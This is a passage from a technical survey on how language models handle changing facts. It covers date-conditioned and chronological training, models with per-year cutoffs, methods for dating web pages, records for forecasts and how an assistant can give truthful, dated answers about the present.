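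A model that searches only when unsure will miss some of these cases, because models often give outdated answers confidently. A model that assumes the year is 2024 may also add "2024" to its search query and retrieve pages from that year, which seem to confirm its old answer. Google's template for Gemini 3 Flash addresses this by requiring the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries.

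No one seems to have published a measurement of how often current models choose to search when an answer has changed since their cutoff. *Time Present and Time Past* compares answers from memory, answers from the correct documents and answers from ten retrieved documents. This separates errors in reading documents from errors in finding them, but what the model receives is fixed in advance, so it never chooses whether to search. Researchers could measure that choice by making search optional and asking about facts that have changed alongside similar facts that have not. They could then check the logs for whether the model searched and which year it put in the query.

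## Training models on text labelled with its date

Retrieval corrects a model's answers one question at a time, and only when the right document turns up. Developers can also change what the model learns in the first place, by giving it the date of each text during training. This is date conditioning. Ordinary training fits the probability of each token given the text before it,

p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

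while date conditioning adds the document's date d:

p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, d).

Suppose a corpus has two pages about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, one from 2012 that gives his club as Real Madrid and one from 2019 that gives it as Juventus. Without the dates, a model can at best give each club a probability of ½, so its average loss on the club's name is log 2. If the dates are included, it can give the correct club a probability of 1, which reduces the loss to zero.

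The two kinds of training are related by

p(x_t | text so far) = Σ_d p(d | text so far) · p(x_t | text so far, d).

With ordinary training, a model learns the left side, an average over all dates, weighted by how much matching text comes from each. That is why 900 old pages outweighed 100 new ones in the transport minister example. With date conditioning, the model learns the terms of the sum separately, and the date in the prompt selects one of them. The model's design doesn't need to change, because the date can be a few words added before the document.

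### A year in front of every text

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this on T5, a family of Google models that fill gaps in a text. They trained already pretrained models for another 300,000 steps on news sentences from 2010 to 2018, with names and dates blanked out. One version was trained without date labels, another was trained with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, and a third consisted of nine separate models, one for each year.

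The researchers then tested the models on questions from Wikidata about facts that change, such as a player's team or a city's mayor. The table gives F1 scores on these questions (higher is better) and perplexity on news articles (lower is better).

| Version | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |
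| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |

The year prefix improved the score by only 1.5 points for the years in the training data. The errors it removed included premature answers as well as outdated ones. Without dates, the model named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, a year too late, and Theresa May as Britain's head of government in 2011, five years too early. It tended to pick whichever name was most prominent over the whole period.

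The date prefix helped larger models more. It did not improve recall of changing facts in the smallest model, with 110 million parameters, but raised it by 2.1 points in the largest, with 11 billion. The benefit shrank slightly when the researchers extended the training period back to 2004, probably because the model then had more dated facts to memorise.

Part of the gain may come from including the year in the test input rather than from training on dated text. The undated model apparently had no year in its input at test time, so nothing indicated which year a question was about. Llama 2 gave more current answers when the prompt named the year, even without training on date-labelled text. A fairer comparison would include the year in the wording of each question for both models.

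The date prefix had a larger effect on updating. Dhingra and colleagues trained the models further on a mix of 2019 articles and older ones. When the mix was half old and half new, the model with prefixes needed 10,000 steps to match one retrained for 300,000 steps on all the data. It also kept nearly all its older facts as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mix. The model without prefixes learned the new facts at the expense of the old ones, because nothing in its input showed that both could be right at different times.

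### Labels for the source

Recent larger-scale work on labels has focused on the text's source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. At 1.6 billion parameters, a model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of one trained without labels on 240 billion. The labels take almost no extra work to add, since web datasets already contain the addresses.

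The last 10% was necessary because models that had always seen a label did badly without one. On a set of hard science questions, such a model scored 28.8% without a label, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. If the labels were dates, training on undated text in this final stage would again teach the model an average over all years. A developer could skip the stage only if every prompt were certain to contain a date, but programmers who call a model directly may not supply one.

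It is unclear whether date labels would speed up training as website names do. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed only 60 billion training tokens, instead of 100 billion, to reach the same result when each document carried its full web address or a finely graded quality score. Quality scores with three grades and labels from 576 categories of topic and format did not have this effect. The researchers did not test dates, but a year label has few possible values, so it may resemble these coarse labels. Their benchmarks also mainly test knowledge that does not change, so they could miss an improvement on facts that depend on the date.

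The position of a label affects what a model can do with it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier and trained a model to cite the right one with its answers. They tried placing the identifier at the start, at the end and after every sentence, and found that a model trained simply to produce it at the end did not learn a general ability to cite. A similar method that used dates instead of identifiers might teach a model to state how old its information is.

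Khalifa and colleagues also found a problem with packing several documents into one training sequence, which developers usually do to save computing time. The model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, so the researchers had to stop it from using one document to predict another. Without that precaution, a model trained on dated text could link a 2014 label to facts from 2024.

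### Training in time order

Developers can also use dates without including them in the training text, by training the model on the oldest text first and the newest last. Text used late in training has extra influence, as the shift in OLMo2's verb tenses after its second stage suggests. This order also suits developers who want to update an existing model instead of training a new one.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated such updates with 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the first month, then continued with each later month in turn. When they used only new text, the models forgot much of what they had learned from older months. The remedy was replay, which mixes old text into each update. In month t, a share α of the text is new, and each of the earlier months supplies

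(1 − α) / (t − 1).

With α fixed at one half, a 3-billion-parameter model nearly matched seven models that the researchers had trained from scratch, one roughly every two years. The updated model used 440 billion tokens, while the seven models used 1.16 trillion in total. When the researchers instead gave every month an equal share, the newest month made up only 0.9% of the text by the last update, and the model predicted current pages much worse.

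Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a stable software library, but made predictions worse for Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and for PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. This would be expected if undated old instructions compete with new ones. Date labels on the replayed text might let a model keep both, as they did for T5, but Li and colleagues did not try them.

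In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models in time order on FineWeb, one with 1.5 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens and the other with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model when training reached the end of each year from 2013 to 2024, so each copy can serve as a model with that year as its cutoff.

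FineWeb's dates are crawl dates, although the researchers describe them as publication dates. Some text can therefore be out of order, since a page from 2005 that was still online in 2024 can appear alongside 2024 news. Text written after a model's cutoff date still stays out of its training data, because a crawler can collect a page only after it has been written.

### A separate model for each year

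Economists and historians want models with early cutoffs because a model trained on text about the outcome of an event cannot fairly forecast it. The tests of prompted cutoffs showed that instructing a model to ignore later knowledge works poorly, so these researchers leave later text out of the training data.

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) first trained ChronoGPT on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, going through them about three times, and then on another 65 billion tokens in yearly steps. This produced 26 models, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Because old text was scarce, they went through the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times to train ChronoBERT, a companion model that fills gaps in a text.

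Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, instead trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, and training it on about 100 billion tokens of text took roughly 2,000 hours on an A100, a processor for AI training. Like Kelly and colleagues, the researchers filtered the text by crawl date.

Later knowledge can also enter through fine-tuning, because developers often have a recent model write the example answers. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues had a model write about 60,000 questions and answers per year using only words from a source document, plus connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded any example that used any other words. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes building a new tokenizer for each yearly model of scientific text, because a tokenizer built in 2025 could contain a token for a word that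 nobody used in 2015.

Leaving out later text seems to reduce general ability only slightly. DatedGPT's average benchmark score was 39.4% with a 2013 cutoff and 41.8% with a 2024 cutoff. The models' small size matters more, as Kelly and colleagues' comparison with Google's Gemma models suggests.

| Model | Parameters | Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-easy) |
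|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 | 1.55 billion | 66.5% | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| DatedGPT, 2024 | 1.3 billion | 70.5% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 | 4 billion | 78.9% | 72.2% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3, no date restriction | 1 billion | 74.8% | 62.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3, no date restriction | 4 billion | 80.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text barely reduces performance. That holds for the first two tests, but on school science their model scores 27 points below the Gemma model of the same size. Missing later text cannot explain this gap, because a 2024 cutoff excludes hardly any web text. The choice of data and the training method are more likely causes.

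A strict cutoff can improve a model's picture of its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. On gap-filling questions, scored by which answer the model gave the highest probability, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text. When the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones.

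None of these models solves the problem of old text outweighing new text. A cutoff at the end of 2024 removes everything from 2025 onwards but leaves the earlier years mixed together without labels. DatedGPT's 2024 model could therefore name a minister who left office in 2021, for the same reason an ordinary model could. The yearly models are more useful for measurement.

### What later text contributes

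In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used ChronoGPT and DatedGPT to test how much models remember about economic outcomes. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above or below 2%. The prompt contained no economic data, so a model could answer only from memory or by guessing. They scored the answers by AUROC, on which random guessing should give about 0.5.

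| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, with a cutoff before each outcome | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.66 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 |

The second row shows that a score above 0.5 on such tests does not prove memory. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.60 on outcomes from 2012 onwards, which it could not have read about. Some dates or eras may make one answer look more natural, and that answer may happen to match what the economy did. The proper comparison is therefore with a model that cannot know the outcome.

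Six of the seven ordinary models did better than the ChronoGPT versions with cutoffs before each outcome, even after a correction for making seven comparisons. They had evidently learned from later text which years had strong growth, although their developers are not known to have labelled that text with dates. The ordinary models also scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than ChronoGPT's 2024 version, whose training data could also have included the outcomes, but none of these differences was statistically significant after the correction. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from later text and how much from other differences, such as model size.

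The effect of such memory on forecasts is harder to measure. Arunkumar and colleagues added each model's reading of Federal Reserve documents to a forecast of current growth. With access to later text, the typical error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller, but with only 150 forecasts, the test could not reliably detect a change below about 9%. Yan and colleagues used 61,290 sets of company headlines. A standard increase in a headline's rating was associated with a next-day share return 0.28 percentage points higher when DatedGPT's cutoff preceded the news, and 0.33 points higher with the 2024 model. A separate test confirmed that the later model's ratings contained extra information. The 2024 model is also slightly better on general benchmarks, which could explain a little of the difference.

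Arunkumar and colleagues also checked OLMo2's stated cutoff directly, by searching its main pretraining corpus for distinctive passages from Federal Reserve statements and minutes. They found 68% of the documents from 2021 or earlier and none from 2023. The last match was a statement of 2 November 2022, more than a year before the end of the model's stated training period. Labelling this corpus by date would therefore have produced no Federal Reserve statements or minutes marked "2023".

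### Dates beyond the last label

Date conditioning does not close the gap between the end of a model's training data and the time the model is used. If the data ends in April 2026 and a user asks a question in December 2026, the model has seen no documents labelled with that date. It has to extrapolate, and it could become less certain, repeat the last answer it learned or invent a new one.

The T5 experiments show both of the first two. When the answer to a question changed in 2019 or 2020, none of the models, which were trained on news up to 2018, could give the new answer. The model with year prefixes did better on those years only because it retained more of the facts that had stayed the same.

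Dhingra and colleagues then changed the year in the question from 2019 through to 2029 and recorded the probability of the answer that was correct in 2018. The earlier formula for facts that change ρ times a year gives a simple standard for what should happen. For an answer from year T, the logarithm of the model's probability in year t should be

log p = −ρ(t − T).

Ideally, a model's confidence in a fact would fall in a straight line over time, and faster for facts that change more often. The T5 model's confidence did fall faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not.

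In a second test, the researchers asked 86 questions about future locations and measured how widely the model spread its probability over a fixed list of cities or countries. The spread grew for events that move every year, such as basketball's All-Star Game. For things that rarely or never move, such as a landmark, it stayed almost constant until 2022 and then grew too, so the model extrapolated sensibly for about four years. In a version without the dated news training, the spread stayed the same throughout.

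The user may never see this caution. In the earlier example, the football club has a 63% chance of having changed its coach, but that 63% is divided among dozens of possible successors, so the old coach's name can easily remain the most probable answer. Software that always picks the most probable words would then repeat that name without any sign of doubt.

A model is more likely to make up an answer when it has no earlier answer to repeat. Yan and colleagues asked DatedGPT's 2024 model about Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the model made up an answer. This is one example from a small model trained without date labels, so a large date-conditioned model may behave differently.

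Models can respond usefully to a label they have never seen. Gao and colleagues put factquizmaster.com, a web address they had invented, before general-knowledge questions and got more correct answers. But the words in that address suggest what kind of text follows, whereas "2027" contains no information about who holds an office that year.

A label for a future year may also mislead the model. In training data that ends in April 2026, "2027" appears mainly in plans and predictions. A 2027 label is supposed to mean that the text was written in 2027, but it could lead the model to describe those plans as current events. Researchers could test this by training a model on labelled text up to 2022 and asking it questions labelled 2023 to 2026, because the outcomes are now known. Until this is tested, a developer can avoid the problem by using the last label from training and telling the user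 that the answer is as of that date.

### Forecasts under a date label

When the training data contains both a forecast and its outcome, labelling each text with the date it was written should separate the two well. In the earlier example of the James Webb Space Telescope, 700 pages were written before the launch and 300 after it, so a model trained without dates would mostly write that the telescope "will launch". Given a date label from after the launch, the model would draw on only the 300 later pages and describe the launch as a past event.

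Date labels may not help with a plan that was quietly abandoned, such as a museum that a city announced in 2014. Every page about the museum is labelled 2014, so a model asked about it in 2024 has no later page to draw on, even if its training data runs to 2025. The model would still have to extrapolate from other museums, and the label might make it more likely to report falsely that the museum opened, because the planned year has clearly passed. Labels could also teach a model how often old plans were carried out, but only from reported outcomes, which favour completed projects.

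A date can also mean two things. In the T5 experiments, "year: 2014" gave the publication year of a news sentence, but in the Wikidata questions it gave the year in which a fact was true. The two years usually match for a statement such as "Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid", but they differ for a 2014 sentence about a museum due to open in 2017. Dhingra and colleagues note that a publication date need not match the events in an article, and such mismatches may be common. About 3.9% of their news sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, but only 2.1% named the year of publication, so nearly half of the sentences that named a year in that range named only a different one.

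A fuller label would give both the date a sentence was written and the date it describes, such as "written 2014, about 2017". This would mark a museum's 2017 opening as a forecast even if the model lost the word "will". Each sentence would need its own label, because one article can report last year's events and announce next year's. The label would also need the true writing date, because a crawl date can make an old plan look new.

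## Finding and recording when a text was written

Web pages rarely come with a reliable writing date. Much of the available evidence only sets a limit, since a page must have been written before it was crawled and after the events it reports. Dating a page therefore usually means narrowing a range of possible dates, and every kind of evidence can lead to a range that excludes the true one.

### Clues on and around a page

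| Evidence | What it usually shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Publication date, as in the address of Quanta Magazine's 2024 report | Many addresses contain no date, and an old date stays there when the text changes |
| Page markup | Publication date, sometimes also the last update | Sites use different tags and change them over the years |
| Last-Modified header, which the web server sends with a page | Last change to the file | Correcting a typo makes an old page look new |
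| Crawl date | Latest possible writing date | It can be more than a decade too late |
| First archived copy | Latest possible date for that version | An archive may find the page late or never |
| Dates in the text | Publication, update or copyright date | They may belong to the subject or to a future deadline |

These clues often disagree. GeoCities hosted personal web pages from 1994 to 2009, and the Internet Archive saved them shortly before the service closed. *Ancient GeoCities* (Kokoshko and Jäschke, 2026) looked for better dates in 55.6 million of these pages. It found a Last-Modified header for 86.6%, but a recognisable creation date, update notice or copyright year in the text of only 5.3%. When a page had both, the two agreed to within a year 59.2% of the time. In most of the other cases, the header was later than the date in the text, probably because the owner had edited the page.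 Nobody knows the true creation dates, so this comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Dates in a text can mislead even when easy to find. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, searched a large collection of Polish print from 1800 to 1918 for signs of later writing. Some of the late years were genuine parts of old texts, such as the final year of a 1908 loan that ran until 1968. Others were scanning errors, such as a 1289 that the software had read as 1989. The catalogue's date field also flagged none of the collection's 13 scans from library lending collections, which hold modern editions.

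Several free programs, including htmldate, search a page's code and text for its publication date. As of June 2026, *Evaluation*, published by htmldate's developers, compares six programs on 1,000 mostly German pages. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right day. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Program | Correct date | Wrong date | No date |
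|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, thorough mode | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast mode | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| articleDateExtractor | 656 | 119 | 225 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |
| date_guesser | 544 | 110 | 346 |

Every page in the test had a clearly identifiable date, so the test can't show how often a program invents a date for an undated page. It also counts a one-day error the same as a ten-year error. Results may differ for other kinds of page. *Harvest* (2021), which describes a program for extracting forum posts, calls the date the hardest field to extract. Extraction rules also go out of date. *Author Unknown* (2024), a study of programs that look for authors' names in news pages, points out that coding habits vary by region and change with the advice of search engines.

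Other programs look for evidence outside the page. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) introduced a tool that searches web archives, search engines and other sources for the earliest trace of an address. Their research group at Old Dominion University, WS-DL, retested it in *Carbon Dating the Web, version 4.0* (2017). Because 109 of the tool's estimates were older than the recorded creation dates, the group used the oldest archived copy as the reference instead. The tool produced an estimate for 890 of 1,200 addresses, and 628 of these estimates (71%) matched the reference date. Since the tool also searches web archives, the 71% partly measures how well it agrees with one of its own sources.

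### Dating a text from its words

Document dating estimates a text's writing date from its content. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *It's High Time*, a survey of systems that answer questions about time, describe an early method from 2005. It counts how often each word occurs in texts from each period, then picks the period t that makes the words of the new text most probable:

score(t) = Σ log p(w | t), summed over every word w in the text.

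Even ordinary phrases can help date a text. Underwood and colleagues give the example of "primary driver", which is rare before 1960, while "real cause" was much more common in the nineteenth century. According to *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), a 2011 method based on word frequencies cut the median error from 50 years to 23 on a collection that included books and Wikipedia biographies.

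Word counts don't capture how the parts of a text relate to each other. Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks*, give the example of an article that mentions 1995 and then an event "four years after". Older methods dated the article close to 1995, but the right answer was 1999. Their program, NeuralDater, links words by grammar, and links events and times by relations such as "before" and "after". A neural network then passes information along these links and gives each possible year a probability. Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar (2019), in *AD3*, improved on this by letting the network learn which words and links matter most.

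Newer methods start from pretrained language models. *BiTimeBERT* (2022) describes a model trained on both the publication dates of news articles and the dates mentioned in them. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, trained copies of a search model to prefer documents from different periods. To date a document, they run it through up to ten of these copies and give all the resulting embeddings to a simple classifier.

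| Method | Texts | Correct year |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rises in word use (2014) | Associated Press news, 1995–2010 | 45.9% |
| NeuralDater | Associated Press news, 1995–2010 | 64.1% |
| AD3 | Associated Press news, 1995–2010 | 68.2% |
| BiTimeBERT | New York Times | 56.1% |
| BiTimeBERT | A newspaper collection with a longer span | 18.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, ten copies | Four possible years, 2018–2021 | 76.6% |

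The percentages are comparable only within the first three rows, because the number of possible years differs. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time on the Associated Press test and 25% of the time on a test with four possible years. A single ordinary search model reached 50.2% on Kim and colleagues' test. When identifying the month, their method was right 27.4% of the time and the ordinary model 22.2%, compared with 8% for random guessing. BiTimeBERT's average error was 0.8 years on the New York Times but 43 years on the other collection.

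A general-purpose model did not date pages especially well either. Kokoshko and Jäschke removed the recognised dates from a sample of GeoCities pages and asked a Qwen3 model for the year each page was created. Its answers differed from the removed dates by 3.2 years on average, even though GeoCities existed for only 16 years.

Errors of this size can hide a change of minister, so content-based estimates are most useful when combined with firm limits on the earliest and latest possible dates. Suppose a classifier gives a page a 20% chance of being from 2022, 30% each for 2023 and 2024, and 20% for 2025. If the page reports an event from March 2023 and the crawler saved it in November 2024, only 2023 and 2024 remain possible, at 50% each.

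### Texts with more than one date

A page edited over many years has no single writing date. If the whole page takes the date of its latest edit, one small change can give a ten-year-old forecast a new date. Wikipedia keeps every revision, so software can date each sentence to the revision that introduced it. For other sites, software can compare archived copies to estimate when each paragraph was added.

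Printed books can also contain text added after they were first published. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* notes that a 1925 book might have received a new preface in a 1960 edition. Luo and colleagues, who trained a model on historical texts, had to remove library stamps and catalogue numbers from scanned books.

Hundreds of sites can publish the same news agency story, each with its own date. Deduplication software already groups near copies, so dataset builders could give each copy the earliest date in its group. But this rule also favors dates that are wrong because they are too early. If each of 20 copies has an independent 5% chance of such an error, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Carbon Date tool had a similar fault. Google's results gave a day without a time, and the tool read this as midnight, which then always counted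 as the earliest evidence. Requiring a second source from about the same time would catch many such errors.

The words in a quotation, reprint or translation can have a different date from the page they appear on. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), which describes a collection of Sinhala texts, notes that a book can be printed centuries after it was written. Dating a text by its content usually gives the older date. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) explains that a program given only the words would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language. This helps when a website republishes an old forecast under a new date. Translations can cause the reverse error. One library in Kocur's collection classified works by literary epoch, so at least 90 later texts, most of them modern translations, were treated as old.

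Machine-written pages are harder still. A model with an April 2026 cutoff could write an article in December 2026 that calls the exponent of matrix multiplication unknown. A later model trained on that article with the label "December 2026" would wrongly learn that the question was still open after OpenAI's proof. Better date extraction can't fix this, because the date is already correct. It would help to know how recent the article's evidence was, which for a model without search is limited by its training cutoff, but few sites publish this information. Human authors who copy old figures create the same problem, but software can do it on a much larger scale.

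### A record for one forecast

A useful record of a forecast needs more than the date it was written. The table shows such a record for the James Webb Space Telescope schedule that NASA announced in June 2018.

| Field | Entry | Can software fill it in? | What an error does to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing date | June 2018 | Often, from the page and archives | A late date makes an old plan look current |
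| Dates of the evidence | No later than June 2018 | Rarely, because few authors give them | Old evidence passes as new |
| Target date | Launch on 30 March 2021 | Usually, if the text gives a full date | The model expects the event in the wrong year |
| Outcome | Missed; launched on 25 December 2021 | For well-covered events | The model learns a false fact |
| Later correction | July 2020 announcement of a launch on 31 October 2021 | Partly, by searching newer pages | A missing link leaves the old plan standing, and a wrong link cancels a valid one |

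Errors can spread from one field to the next. If a forecast is for "next spring", the target date depends on the writing date, and the target date determines where to look for the outcome. Suppose software gets the writing date right 90% of the time and, when every earlier field is right, gets the target date right 95% of the time, the outcome 90%, and the correction 80%. Then all four fields are right in about 62% of records (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80).

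The outcome field needs at least four values: happened, did not happen, not yet due, and due but without any report. With only "yes" and "no", software would have to guess about the planned museum that the city quietly dropped. The outcome also needs its own date. If builders put "launched in December 2021" into a training text labelled June 2018, the model would learn that people in 2018 knew the launch date. Builders should keep the outcome in the record, or add it to the corpus as a separate text with a later label.

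The writing date of an undated page has to be a range. For IFLScience's article on matrix multiplication, the range would be "2024, after the Quanta Magazine interview", recorded with the clues that support it. The target date would stay blank because the article doesn't give one.

Wrong dates do more damage than missing ones. In the transport minister example, suppose the software wrongly dates 5% of the 900 older pages to after the handover. Those 45 pages would join the 100 newer ones and lower the probability of the successor's name from 100% to 100/145 = 69%. If the software leaves them undated and builders label them "undated", the probability stays at 100%. Builders should therefore check what share of a program's dates are wrong. In htmldate's comparison, that share was 7.0% for goose3, 7.6% for htmldate's fast mode and 9.2% for its thorough mode. The fast mode looks like the best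 compromise, since it dates far more pages than goose3.

### What corpora and disclosure rules record

Public corpora such as FineWeb mostly record only when someone collected a text. The file format of Dolma, Ai2's open corpus, has separate fields for when a document was created and when Ai2 acquired it, but the creation date is optional and can be a best guess.

Documentation standards usually cover whole datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks when the data was collected and whether it was created in the same period. It gives a recent crawl of old news articles as an example of a mismatch. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has published provenance standards that include a date range for when the data was generated. Such a range is too coarse for forecasts, because "2010 to 2025" covers both NASA's June 2018 launch schedule and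 the actual launch.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. The audit focused on licences, sources and creators. For age, it recorded when each dataset was published, but the text inside could have been written at any time before then.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers report the month in which they last acquired data. For crawled data, they also report the period of collection and the domain names that supplied the most content. They do not have to report when the text was written, so a developer that collected ten-year-old pages in 2026 can complete the form correctly without revealing the pages' age.

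### Cost, privacy and false precision

Reading dates from page code takes fairly little work if builders do it before they discard the code. Searching archives takes much more. WS-DL's public server could handle only 50 requests at a time, and searches for heavily archived sites such as apple.com could take minutes and then fail. At one second each, a billion searches would take 32 years if run one after another, or about 12 days with 1,000 running at once. Checking the outcomes of forecasts is slower still, since a person may have to read several reports. Builders could limit archive searches and outcome checks to texts whose claims are likely to change, such as announcements, prices and lists of officeholders.

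Detailed records can also harm privacy. The exact minute of a forum post makes it easier to connect an anonymous author with other accounts, and a revision history can preserve a name or an accusation that someone later removed. The month is enough for most training purposes, and builders can store the date a claim changed without keeping the deleted text.

The most serious objection is false precision. When a GeoCities page gave only a year, Kokoshko and Jäschke entered 1 July. This is a sensible midpoint, but a program that reads the file later can't distinguish it from an exact date. Underwood and colleagues' program for dating short historical passages has an error score of 16.7 years for texts from 1831 to 1930. When it gives a date of 1907 for a passage meant to sound like 1880, they consider the result uninformative by itself and compare it with the program's estimates for genuine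 passages from around 1880. Piryani and colleagues warn that most systems for answering questions about time treat all dates as exact, so they are likely to treat a single guessed day in a record as fact. Recording a range avoids this, and developers can include the range in the training label, for example as "written between 2022 and 2024".

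## What a truthful assistant should say about the present

Even if every training text carried a correct writing date, an assistant's information would be months old when someone asked it a question. It could still answer honestly, just as a sailor who comes home after half a year without news can truthfully say who was prime minister in the spring. But if the sailor knows there has been an election since and says "the prime minister is Smith", the statement misleads listeners into thinking the sailor has heard the result, even if Smith won.

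The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, by default rules out intentionally making untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. When a fact may have changed, the age of the answer is such information. People disagree about whether a language model can deliberately withhold anything, but a developer can still apply the standard to the model's answers by checking whether a reader can tell which date each one describes.

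### Four answers about a bridge

Suppose a city plans in June 2026 to open a bridge in September, and in December a user asks whether the bridge is open. The assistant's training data ends in June, so it contains the plan but not the outcome.

| Kind of answer | Example | If the bridge opened on time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "Yes, it opened in September." | True | False |
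| Blanket disclaimer | "My information may be out of date." | True, but says nothing about the bridge | The same |
| Dated statement | "As of June 2026, the city planned to open it in September. I don't know whether it did." | True | True |
| Checking first | "The city's traffic page, updated today, lists it as open" (or as closed). | True if the page is right | True if the page is right |

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose that a confident right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a confident wrong answer is worth −k. A plain assertion then beats silence only if its probability p of being right satisfies

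p > k / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the probability p that the answer is right has to exceed 75% for answering to do more good than harm on average. If only 60% of such bridges open on schedule, the assistant would do better to say nothing than to say yes.

The dated statement has no obvious place in OpenAI's ranking, because it is a confident and correct answer to a slightly different question. It stays true whatever happened to the bridge, and the user can see from it what to look up. But it doesn't settle whether the bridge is open, so it is little use to someone already driving there.

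A blanket disclaimer fails because it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If one answer in ten is outdated and every answer carries the warning, the user learns only that the risk is 10%. If the assistant instead warned only about the fifth of its answers that Elbadry and colleagues' drift probe would flag, about 32% of the answers with a warning would be outdated, compared with 5% of the rest.

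Including a date is not enough if the sentence still presents an old figure as current. One of the bad answers in OpenAI's document cites the 2022 census but gives Paraguay's population as "currently 6,109,644". In the good version, the assistant searches the web first and gives an estimate "as of January 8, 2025". In another example, about a baseball team's players, a list "as of August 2023" is acceptable without a search.

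A dated statement also needs the right date, and models are unreliable about where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports tests on 2,226 facts in which some models claimed to know the answer less often than they answered correctly, and others more often. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onwards. When the system prompt suggested that the model's cutoff was in that month, it produced information about the 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which nobody had announced before 8 November. If that model had said "my information ends in October 2023", the statement would have been false.

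### How quickly facts go out of date

Suppose that facts of some kind change ρ times a year on average, at random moments. Divide the t years since the cutoff into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about ρt/n, so the chance that none of them contains a change is (1 − ρt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ρt) as n grows. The chance that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

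s = 1 − e^(−ρt),

the formula that Elbadry and colleagues compared with their probe.

The name of Anthropic's most capable generally available model changes often. According to Anthropic's pages, it was Fable 5 from 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 by 1 September and Fable 5.2 from 9 November. Two changes in five months is about 4.8 a year, though an estimate from two events is rough. The other two rates in the table are based on assumptions that ministers serve four years on average and that regulators revise a workplace safety limit every 20 years.

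| Fact | Changes per year (ρ) | Chance of a change after 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best available model | 4.8 | 33% | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| A minister | 0.25 | 2% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| A workplace safety limit | 0.05 | 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The formula works badly for scheduled changes. If a law lowers a tax on 1 January, the chance that the old rate has changed is close to zero on 31 December and close to 100% a day later. An assistant whose training data includes the schedule should use the schedule instead.

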